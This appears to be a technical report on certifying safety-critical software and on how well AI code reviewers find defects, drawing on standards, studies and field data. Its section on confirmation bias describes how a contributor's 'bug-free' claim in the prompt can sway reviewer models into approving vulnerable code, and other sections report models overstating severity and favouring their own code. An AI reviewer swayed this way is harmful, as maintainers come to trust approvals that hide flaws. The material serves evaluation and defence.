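The repaired handler can still leak secrets. Suppose the program stores each incoming record in the same 4,096-byte buffer, and the caller passes 4,096 as `rec_len` instead of the number of bytes that arrived. An attacker sends 8 bytes and states a payload length of 4,000. The request passes the comparison because 4,003 is less than 4,096, and every read stays inside the buffer. But everything after the first 8 bytes is left over from earlier messages, and the function sends it to the attacker.

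Every pointer stays within its array and `handle` checks its parameters, so a sound analyser has no violation to report. The fault is that the caller and `handle` use `rec_len` with different meanings, and a general coding rule can't specify what a particular parameter is meant to represent.

Faults of this type seem to be common. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) examined 50 randomly sampled vulnerabilities and classed 40 as semantic, meaning that they depend on what the code is for. Of these 40, 21 were difficult to express as a rule. One was a comparison whose running time revealed information, which was dangerous only because the comparison was part of a sign-in procedure. The sample is small, and the paper promotes a model-based tool for finding such faults, so its authors had some interest in a high count.

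### What certifiers accept as evidence

Certifiers therefore ask for much more than compliance with coding rules. The main documents are these:

| Document | Field | Role |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Sets the objectives that developers must meet and the evidence they must keep |
| DO-333 | Aircraft software | Explains how formal methods can meet some of those objectives |
| DO-330 | Mainly aircraft software | Explains how to qualify a tool, that is, show that it is fit to rely on |
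| IEC 61508 | Electrical and electronic safety systems in general | Defines four safety integrity levels, with stricter methods at the higher ones |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and sets the rigour of the work accordingly |

All of these standards require developers to link each safety requirement to the code that implements it and to the reviews and tests that confirm it. In an example from Zinovyeva and colleagues, engine speed must stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. A comment above the function cites this requirement by number, and the function compares the speed with both limits. An auditor can trace the link in either direction and easily spot code that serves no requirement. ISO 26262 also calls for evidence about individual software components, including their safety requirements and unit test results (*The Impact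 of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026).

DO-333 already lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests, provided they justify the method, though they still have to run some tests on the real hardware. Few developers use such options. Autexier, in *On using large language models pre-trained on digital twins as oracles*, writes that industry uses formal methods only where it has to, as at the higher levels of IEC 61508, or where failure would be extremely expensive.

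### Why tools need qualification

Suppose a manufacturer has an engineer check every function for reads outside an array, then replaces the engineer with an analyser. If the analyser misses the bug in `handle`, later steps may not catch it. The certifier now has to rely on the analyser instead of the engineer, so the manufacturer must show that the analyser does what the engineer did.

In aviation, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires, unless somebody verifies its output (AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*). The rule covers compilers and code generators, which can put errors into the software, as well as checkers, which can only fail to find them. ISO 26262 likewise requires developers to justify their confidence in tools.

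To qualify a tool, users write down exactly what it must do in their project, test it against that description and keep its version fixed. Vendors sell much of this ready-made. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* contains requirements for the company's tools, along with automated tests that customers run on their own installations.

This procedure is poorly suited to language models. Hardware AI Review's *Why Hardware Certification Programs Are Starting to Demand AI Tool Qualification* points to three difficulties. The same input can produce different answers, so a test that passes once may fail when repeated. The model's behavior is hard to specify precisely enough to test. The vendor may also update the model, after which earlier test results no longer apply.

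A manufacturer could remove two of these difficulties by running its own frozen copy of a model with random sampling switched off, but it would still be hard to say what the tests had established. An analyser follows a known algorithm, so a well-chosen set of tests gives some reason to expect the right answer on new code. Nobody yet knows for which programs a reviewer model is reliable, and a model that finds the bug in `handle` may miss it after someone renames the variables. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, but the standards were developed for them and require independent checks, which limit the effects of that inconsistency.

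Qt's *Axivion for AI Powered Workflows* states that current generative models cannot meet the requirements for qualification, so the company keeps them out of its analyser and uses them only to explain and prioritise the analyser's findings. Assessors such as TÜV and UL have no formal criteria for accepting model-generated certification evidence, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026).

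A manufacturer can still use a model to generate code. The model needs no qualification if engineers verify its code as thoroughly as they would verify handwritten code, but then the manufacturer saves nothing on review.

If an unqualified model repairs `handle` and writes a proof that the function reads nothing outside the record, a proof checker can verify the model's output. The exception in the aviation rule then appears to cover the model, so only the checker would need qualification. Unlike the model, the checker suits the qualification procedure well because it is small, it gives the same answer every time, and its users can state its task exactly.

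The manufacturer still has to approve the specification, and qualifying a verification tool takes work. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) generates tests for tools that verify designs drawn in Simulink, a graphical language common in car and aircraft engineering. The tests check whether a tool handles numbers exactly as the design does, bit for bit. Otherwise, a proof about idealised numbers could miss an overflow in the real controller.

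### What regulators have said

Regulators have recently published mostly on AI that operates inside a product, and much less on AI that writes or checks ordinary code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. It covers systems that learn from data and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

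EASA's reasons for caution about AI in aircraft also apply to AI tools. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA notes that learned systems behave in ways that are hard to describe fully through requirements, and that these systems may be sensitive to model updates.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has no rule or advisory document on AI-produced aircraft designs, according to *BWB and AI* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions. The consultancy expects the agency to hold such designs to the same safety requirements as any other. For cars, the nearest equivalent is an industry document, ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 to AI components within the vehicle. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance also concerns AI functions inside devices.

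Existing aviation rules allow a manufacturer to add an unqualified reviewer model to its human reviews, but not to drop a required review because the model found no problems.

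## How well AI reviewers find defects

A reviewer model is a useful addition to human review if it finds defects that people miss without raising so many false alarms that people stop reading its reports. This depends partly on the pipeline, the program that selects the model's input and handles its output.

### A review pipeline step by step

Sashiko reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In March, Gushchin (2026) presented it in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* as a free service that reads every change sent to the main kernel mailing list. Google, his employer, pays for the computing. The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* divides each review into eleven stages.

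The model sees the change and may also see related earlier changes, other files, and notes on the relevant part of the kernel. The changed lines alone are often not enough. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on pull requests written by AI agents and found that 6.5 per cent named existing code outside the change. One reviewer's entire comment told the agent to use a helper function from a file that the agent hadn't touched. Checking the repaired `handle` also requires looking at code outside the change, because its safety depends on what its callers pass as `rec_len`.

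In the first seven stages, the model checks the overall design, whether the code does what its description claims, the flow of execution, memory handling, locking between simultaneous tasks, security, and hardware use, one per stage. The security stage covers reads outside a buffer, so it should flag the unchecked `n` in the original `handle`.

The next three stages filter these suspicions. The model merges duplicates, then compares the remaining suspicions with those it has dismissed and keeps only the ones that hold up when checked against the code. If it objected to `n` in one stage and dismissed the objection in another because the caller rejects malformed records, it should now look for that check in the caller. The model then verifies what is left and estimates its severity. In the last stage, it writes an email to the developers.

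Sashiko doesn't run the code to confirm a suspicion, but some other pipelines do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searches whole projects for vulnerabilities. The model gets the program and its source code in a container with no internet access. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to confirm or reject the guess. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reads a Python module's code and documentation to work out what should always be true of the module, then writes and runs tests that search for counterexamples.

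Nobody can confirm an approval in this way, but *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a partial remedy called CODE-AUGUR. When the system's agent judges a piece of code secure, it must state the conditions that judgment depends on. The system writes those conditions into the project's source so that testing can reveal violations. For the repaired `handle`, one condition would be that `rec_len` equals the number of bytes that arrived.

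Other models or people can do the second pass. In one experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents review each other's findings on a shared forum, while a separate agent decided which were new and valid. Anthropic sent the most important bug reports from another set to three human experts, who spent an average of an hour on each. It discarded any bug that at least one expert was unsure about, and the researchers then checked the rest. Few companies could afford this much expert review for every change.

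In the Linux kernel, a maintainer (the person responsible for a part of the code) decides what to do about Sashiko's email, but on GitHub it is often unclear whether a person makes that decision. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, though some maintainers may have read the changes without commenting. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments.

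### Recall, precision and base rates

Precision is the share of a reviewer's reports that are real defects. It can be very low even when the reviewer is right about most of the code. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 changes are vulnerable, and that a reviewer model catches half of these but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe changes:

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable changes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
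| Safe changes | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 100 of the 1,080 reports identify real vulnerabilities, a precision of about 9 per cent. If each report takes half an hour to check, engineers will spend 540 hours finding those 100. Approval is also weak evidence that a change has no vulnerability, since 2 per cent of changes were vulnerable before the review and 1.1 per cent of the approved ones still are.

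The general formula uses the recall `r`, the share `f` of safe changes that the reviewer wrongly flags, and the base rate `b`, which is the share of all changes that are vulnerable:

```
precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))
```

In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only to 17 per cent, because safe changes far outnumber vulnerable ones. Cutting false alarms from 10 per cent of safe changes to 1 per cent instead would raise it to about 50 per cent. Precision depends just as much on the base rate. If 2,000 of the changes were vulnerable, the reviewer would have a precision of 56 per cent with its original recall and false alarm rate, so precision measured on a test set full of bugs doesn't carry over to ordinary work.

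Filtering usually lowers recall somewhat. If a second pass removed nine in ten of the false reports and one in five of the true ones, 80 true and 98 false reports would remain. Precision would rise to 45 per cent, but the reviewer would miss 120 vulnerable changes instead of 100.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between precision and recall on 200 pull requests. At its highest recall, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote 4,580 comments and found 28.9 per cent of the known issues, with a precision of 7.2 per cent. The paper's own tool, which uses a separate pass to remove comments contradicted by the change itself, reached 33.9 per cent precision and 20 per cent recall in its best overall configuration. Which result is preferable depends on how much time people have to read the comments. The tool's developers ran this comparison.

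### Anthropic's study of logic bugs

Anthropic has tested how much a model benefits from information about what the code is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* described the study in December 2026. The study covered logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often an unwritten one. The repaired `handle` has such a bug when its caller passes the buffer's size as `rec_len`.

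The researchers chose 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, a database, eight in the image library image-png, and the other four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each repair and had it look for the bug in four ways:

- **Agentic code review:** the model reads the code, forms hypotheses about what is wrong and tests them.
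- **Informal correctness proof:** the model argues in ordinary language that the code is correct, and a step that fails may reveal a bug. No proof checker is involved.
- **Model-assisted fuzzing:** the model helps a fuzzer to search for inputs that expose the bug.
- **Model-driven symbolic execution:** the model directs a tool that runs the program on symbols instead of particular values, to work out which inputs lead to which results.

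The model had only the source code in the blind trials, and in the informed trials it also received the rule that the code violated. It had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any input made the old and repaired versions of the program behave differently.

| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
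| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

This scoring method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning from luck. Fuzzing found nothing in the blind trials, which suggests that lucky hits were rare. The method also doesn't measure precision, because the model could submit hundreds of useless inputs without penalty.

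Newer models found many more bugs in blind code review. Of the nine models the researchers tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Some of this improvement could come from memory, since newer models may have read about the bugs in training. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed later.

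For nine of the 21 bugs, no model recognised the bug when asked about it. Sonnet 4.5 found none of these nine, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement. It may explain some, because Mythos 5.2 found ten of the other twelve, a higher rate. A model might also recognise a bug on seeing the code even if it didn't recall it when asked, and nine bugs are too few for a precise estimate.

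The trials also found 316 other bugs in these old versions. The researchers used a language model to verify these reports and remove duplicates. Anthropic said 189 were already fixed or known to maintainers, which is good evidence that those were real. It was still reporting the other 127, so counting those as real relied on the model's judgment.

### Was the missing rule the main obstacle?

Giving the model the rule nearly doubled the score for code review and raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21. This suggests that the model could reason well enough about the code but mainly had trouble determining what had to be true of it.

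The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because giving the model the rule revealed more than the program's intended behaviour. The model could also infer that the rule was broken, and the rule probably narrowed down where to look. It may also have helped the model recall similar bugs from its training data. A real project has hundreds of rules, and the code obeys nearly all of them. A fairer test would be to give the model a long list of rules that includes the broken one, or to name the faulty function without giving the rule.

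*The Bug That Shipped*, an informal experiment with five models, has the same weakness. One of its bugs made a scheduled job run twice. When the models reviewed their own code in response to an open-ended question, four never noticed the bug and the fifth noticed it 8 per cent of the time. All five found it every time when asked about it directly, but that question pointed them to the problem.

The rule also wasn't enough by itself, since fuzzing with it found only one bug. Anthropic's researchers conclude more cautiously that forming a hypothesis from the source code alone remains difficult. The results support that, and they also suggest that a team should write down what its code must do even if nobody intends to prove anything. The rule that `rec_len` must equal the number of bytes that arrived gives a reviewer model good reason to inspect the callers, where the fault is.

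Both of the better methods also found previously undisclosed bugs in current software. Code review found a flaw that could let a chip's security component run unverified firmware, and another that could give a local user full control of a Mac. Informal proofs found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. This checker is a modern relative of Necula and Lee's proof-carrying packet filters.

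### Sashiko in use

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. Developers who fix a kernel bug usually add a "Fixes:" tag identifying the change that introduced it, so he could run Sashiko on those changes and count how many of the bugs it found. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53 per cent, up from the low thirties a couple of months earlier.

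The test shows that Sashiko can catch many bugs that people miss. The Linux Foundation's documentation says that Sashiko is therefore "in some sense" already above the human level, but the sample contained only bugs that had got past human reviewers, so the human score had to be zero. A separate benchmark, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), also included bugs that people had caught before merging. Its best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 per cent of those and 64.2 per cent of the bugs that people had caught only afterwards.

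False reports are harder to count, because somebody has to examine each one. Sashiko's documentation puts the rate of false reports within 20 per cent, based on limited manual checks, and says that most of them fall in a grey zone. It also warns that Sashiko may find different bugs if it reviews the same change again. Outside estimates are somewhat worse. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 48 review threads that found 16 reviews incorrect. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman received 60 problems with fixes from an AI tool, and told The Register that about a third were wrong but still pointed to a fairly real problem (PC Gamer's *Major Linux kernel dev says we 'can't ignore' AI*).

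Maintainers answered 21.2 per cent of Sashiko's emails and confirmed 9.3 per cent of its reports, according to Wu and colleagues. The unconfirmed reports weren't necessarily false, since more than half of all kernel patches also received no response in the past year.

Wu and colleagues built ReproCue, a tool that tries to turn a written bug report into a small program that triggers the bug. It learns from old bugs what such a program needs in each part of the kernel, runs each candidate program in a virtual machine and revises it if it fails. ReproCue succeeded for 49 of 100 recent Sashiko reports, and maintainers confirmed 69.4 per cent of the reports that came with a working program.

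Selection explains some of that increase, because a false report cannot yield a working program. But 69.4 per cent is 34 out of 49 reports, so about a third of the original 100 were real even if the other 51 were all false. If those 100 were typical, maintainers had been leaving many correct reports unconfirmed. The researchers were testing their own tool, but the kernel's maintainers confirmed the reports.

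In one disputed case, a developer had moved a memory access from inside a loop to just before it. Sashiko's objection applied only when the list was empty, because the old code would then have skipped the loop and the access with it. The developer accepted the objection after seeing a program that created an empty list. The discussion took about 50 hours, and ReproCue later produced such a program in about one hour.

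A false report wastes a maintainer's time and, if it is convincing, may also lead a developer to break correct code, as the commenter iabervon pointed out in the LWN discussion *False positive identification rate* (2026). Paf, who uses Sashiko, replied that this concern was overblown because he had yet to see Sashiko wrongly insist on a fix. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a related failure that followed a reasonable review. Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser read colour values, and a reviewer model asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke the fix.

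Linux kernel developers have argued about whether to use AI reviewers at all. During a dispute over Sashiko in July 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said that it was not an anti-AI project (Ferreira, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, 2026).

### How developers respond to AI comments

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 comments by AI agents in 342 Python repositories on GitHub. They are university researchers and were not testing their own tool. They left Claude and Devin out of the comparison because the two had written only 78 comments combined.

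| Agent | Comments | Marked resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

These percentages measure how often somebody marked a discussion as resolved, which a developer can do without changing any code, so they are not precision. Many of the comments had little to do with safety. Functional defects accounted for 18 per cent of Copilot's resolved comments and documentation for 20 per cent, while about 88 per cent of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects. Copilot's higher rate therefore doesn't show that it is better at finding bugs.

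Not all of the unresolved comments were wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions in which a developer had replied to an unresolved comment. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved, and in 112 the code was intentional. The agent's suggestion was incorrect in 67. In another 12, the agent had missed an existing fix; one developer replied that the check was four lines above. But pull request authors replied to only 655 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, so nobody knows what, if anything, was wrong with most of them.

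*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) used a stricter measure, whether the code changed in response to the discussion. Across 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, code changed more often when people reviewed human-written code than when an AI agent was involved. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of the comments, because people may be more willing to act on a colleague's comment.

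Benchmarks can avoid that problem by scoring reviewers against known defects, but the scores then depend on which defects are listed. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) measures whether agents raise the same issues as human reviewers did, so an agent gets no credit for a real defect that no human noticed. It also found that agents often focus on different aspects of the code than humans do. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* uses 1,800 review tasks based on bugs that people had verified. An agent succeeds if the bug is among its top five comments, even if the other four are useless. Agents did worse on large or mixed changes and on changes that were themselves bug fixes, and they were sometimes misled by a change's description.

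*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tested more directly whether review improves code. One company's model wrote a fix for a GitHub issue, another company's model reviewed it, and the first model decided what to change. Hidden tests checked the fix before and after the review. Across the 40 runs that finished, the review never changed whether a fix passed. The study used only 12 issues, which the models might have seen before, and hidden tests can miss improvements.

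### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

The largest set of field results comes from Anthropic, which uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which on 2 November stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
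| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, far above the 9 per cent in the worked example. The rate is higher partly because the model can run the program before it reports anything. The firms reproduce each bug themselves, so the figure doesn't depend on Claude's judgment, although Anthropic hires the firms.

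The 94.2 per cent rate applies only to the candidates that the firms have reviewed, a sixth of the total. Anthropic gives priority to findings of high or critical severity, so the rest may well contain more false reports. The rate also counts bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Recall is unknown because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities Claude missed in the same projects.

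Claude Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed vulnerabilities" in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but the project rejected four of them, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called the excitement about the model mainly marketing, though he also said that AI tools find security flaws much better than older analysers. Such tools had already helped to remove two or three hundred bugs from curl, so there may have been little left to find.

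Claude also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 findings examined had the wrong severity, and 13 of those were rated too high. Severity depends on how people use the software, which is hard to tell from the source code. A maintainer who prioritized reports by Claude's severity ratings would spend time on the wrong ones.

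Only about 12 per cent of the reported findings have a patch. Some reports may be mistaken, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without the outside review. Duplicates have also inflated the totals. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reports fell in November after the company found that many described the same bugs. But much of the gap seems to come from a shortage of people. Anthropic says human review limits how many bugs it can report, and it has many confirmed bugs it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. By May, some projects had asked it to hold back further reports until they had dealt with the ones they already had.

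## Why AI reviewers miss defects, and why a second reviewer may not help

A company short of human reviewers can easily add more AI reviewers, but how much they help depends on why the first one missed a bug. If it missed the bug by chance, another review will probably find it. If it wasn't given a file it needed, or misread a pattern that other models also misread, the next reviewer will probably miss the bug for the same reason.

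### Missing context

No reviewer can find a flaw without the information needed to recognize it. The repaired `handle` is safe only if its callers pass the number of bytes that arrived, but this requirement isn't written in the function. Showing the model the callers lets it check what they pass, but it also needs to know the rule, which the project may never have written down. In Anthropic's study of logic bugs, giving the model the rule that the code broke nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found.

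Models can also fail to connect the relevant files even when they have them all. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, compared Claude models' reports on small JavaScript programs with those of Snyk Code, a static analyser that the researchers' employer sells. In the largest program, which handles users' attachments in several places, Snyk Code reported path traversal flaws, which let a user reach files outside the intended folder. The model that scored best on that program could read every file but missed all of these flaws in all five runs. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that models also often misread the order in which code runs when its control flow is complicated.

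The best remedy is to give the reviewer a written specification of what the code must do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites an industrial trial in which developers' adoption of AI suggestions was 90.9 per cent higher when the reviewer worked from human-written specifications than with an ordinary AI reviewer. Higher adoption does not prove higher accuracy, but the direction is consistent with Anthropic's result.

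### Different findings on repeated runs

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, and an early choice about which file to open can change the rest of a review. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability, using five prompts and running each combination three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result all three times for 95 per cent of the combinations of plugin and prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 for 75 per cent, and two Qwen models for 50 per cent. However, Gemini also had the most cases that it missed every time, so a model that gives consistent results is not necessarily accurate.

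Tal and colleagues found that luck affected some reports much more than others. Of 158 findings that matched Snyk Code's list, 134 appeared in all five identical runs, while 80 of the 161 that didn't match appeared only once. But a report can appear in every run and still be false. In one program, a function called `dbQuery` only prints its input and returns an empty list, yet all 25 runs reported that an attacker could use it to tamper with a database, although there was no database. In another program, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that Snyk Code had missed, and Snyk thinks the models were probably right.

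The usual remedy for missed defects is to combine the findings from several runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran ten identical scans of the image library Pillow, which produced between 125 and 147 findings each. A typical scan reported one of the five vulnerabilities that the researchers tracked, and the ten scans together reported four. Repeating the scan recovered vulnerabilities that had been missed by chance, but it didn't help when the scanner lacked the necessary knowledge. *SWR-Bench* (2025) also found that merging several reviews of the same change raised recall.

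When a team pools reviews by counting every bug that any run reports, extra runs can raise both recall and the number of false alarms, but can't lower either. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) therefore gives the false-alarm rate beside every recall figure, which seems the right practice for anyone who pools reviews.

### Persuasion by descriptions and comments

A reviewer model reads the author's claims about the code along with the code, and a confident claim can change the model's verdict. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, March 2026) measured this on 247 vulnerable files. When the prompt described a file as free of a particular type of bug, the share of files the models flagged fell by 16 to 93 percentage points.

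| Model | Flagged, neutral prompt | Flagged, "bug-free" prompt | Real flaw identified, neutral prompt | Real flaw identified, "bug-free" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

The headline range exaggerates the loss. With a neutral prompt, these models also flagged 68 to 97 per cent of files in which developers had already fixed the vulnerability, so many of the flags on vulnerable files were indiscriminate. When the researchers checked by hand whether each report named the real flaw, the losses ranged from under 4 points to 28. The models are also old and mostly small, so current ones may not react as strongly. Even so, a sentence in the prompt made GPT-4o-mini lose nine-tenths of its correct findings.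 Hostile contributors can exploit this to get vulnerable code approved.

The remedy is to hide the author's description and tell the model to ignore such claims. In follow-up tests, instructions alone restored detection in every affected case with one review tool. With another tool, combining instructions with hiding the description restored detection in about 94 per cent of cases.

But a reviewer who doesn't see the description loses context, because it may be the only place where the author says what the code is for. A team can get most of both benefits by first running a review without the description and then checking separately whether the code does what the description claims.

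### Leniency towards a model's own code

A model may approve its own code because it favours text that resembles its own, or because it repeats the mistake it made when writing the code. If a model wrote `handle` assuming that `rec_len` always equals the number of bytes received, it will probably assume the same when it reviews the function.

Researchers measure leniency by comparing verdicts with test results. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) takes the share of functions a model approves and subtracts the share that pass their tests. If a model approves 80 of 100 functions and 60 pass, its score is +0.2. A higher score on its own code than on other models' code suggests that it is lenient towards itself. A model can score zero and still be a poor judge, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025)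 warns against using raw ratings instead, since a good model may rate its own answers highly simply because they are better.

Much of AI judges' apparent favouritism towards related models may come from shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, and in some cases especially to models from the same company. This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct, and related models give the same wrong answers more often.

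Using a different model helps with both causes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two self-reviews found 53 of 150 known errors, while a self-review plus a review by a different model found 77. Hiding who wrote the code helps only with favouritism. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) isolates favouritism by keeping the code identical and telling the judge that it came from the judge's own model family.

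### Confident false reports

Models describe bugs that don't exist as fluently as real ones. Mitropoulos and colleagues examined 160 false reports on repaired files. Between 12 and 20 per cent of those about memory errors arose because the model, much like a crude pattern matcher, flagged a risky function such as `memcpy` and disregarded the check that made it safe.

The prompt can also make an AI reviewer less accurate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which is about models that overcorrect code, notes that leading instructions can sway a model's judgment, a particular concern when the prompt also asks for explanations and fixes. More elaborate prompts don't reliably help. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites a study in which they led to more misjudgments about whether code met its requirements.

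The reports also take a lot of time to check. Neef and colleagues' experiment produced over 1,600 findings, 48 of them in a single report, and the researchers said they didn't have the capacity to validate them all. Checking them at half an hour each would have taken over 800 hours. Developers with that many findings to check will start to dismiss reports unread, including the correct ones, as Holzmann saw happen with analyser warnings.

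The best remedy is to require each report to include a failing test, one that the code would pass if the reported bug weren't there. Linux maintainers confirmed a far larger share of Sashiko's reports when the reports came with a program that triggered the bug. Pairing the model with a person also helps. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites earlier work in which people using a critic model reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone.

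### "No issues found"

A reader can't tell from an empty report whether the code is safe, the model never examined the relevant part, or the model examined that part and misunderstood it.

In Responsive Lightbox, one of the plugins Neef and colleagues tested, none of the six models found the known vulnerability in any of 90 attempts. The plugin escapes visitors' text, replacing characters that a browser might treat as code. A later step rewrites the escaped text, which can undo the protection. In the logs, models that analysed this code identified the escaping and concluded that an attack was impossible. The flaw also matters only if the site's owner has switched on a particular option, which may have led some models to skip it.

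Chance is a poor explanation for the 90 misses, and all six models seem to have had the same blind spot. Even if each attempt had only a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, all 90 would fail in only about one in a hundred such experiments.

A team should treat an empty report as weak evidence that a type of bug is absent unless it knows the reviewer's recall for that type. Asking the reviewer to list what it checked and assumed, as CODE-AUGUR does, at least gives people claims to test.

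### What independence would buy

Two reviewers are independent if knowing that one missed a bug makes it no more likely that the other missed it. Suppose that each misses a share `p` of bugs, and that the correlation between their misses is `c`, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they miss exactly the same bugs. The share that both miss is:

```
both miss = p² + c × p × (1 − p)
```

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of defects and their errors are independent, together they miss 4 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent. The second reviewer still reduces the share of missed defects from 20 to 12 per cent, but that is three times what two independent reviewers would miss.

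With more than two reviewers, it matters a great deal where the correlation comes from. Suppose that 10 per cent of bugs are invisible to every model, and that each reviewer also misses one in nine of the rest by chance, so that it still misses 20 per cent overall:

| Reviewers | Bugs missed if errors are independent | Bugs missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
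| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The bugs that all five reviewers miss are almost exactly the ones that none of them can detect. A manager who assumed the reviewers were independent would expect all five to miss about 3 bugs in 10,000, but they actually miss about 1,000. Yet the correlation between any two of these reviewers is only 0.44, which doesn't look alarming.

False alarms still increase with each added reviewer. If each of the five wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe changes, and these mistakes are independent, about 41 per cent of safe changes will receive at least one false alarm.

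### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, the majority should be wrong on about three inputs in a million. Airbus used a related scheme with two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

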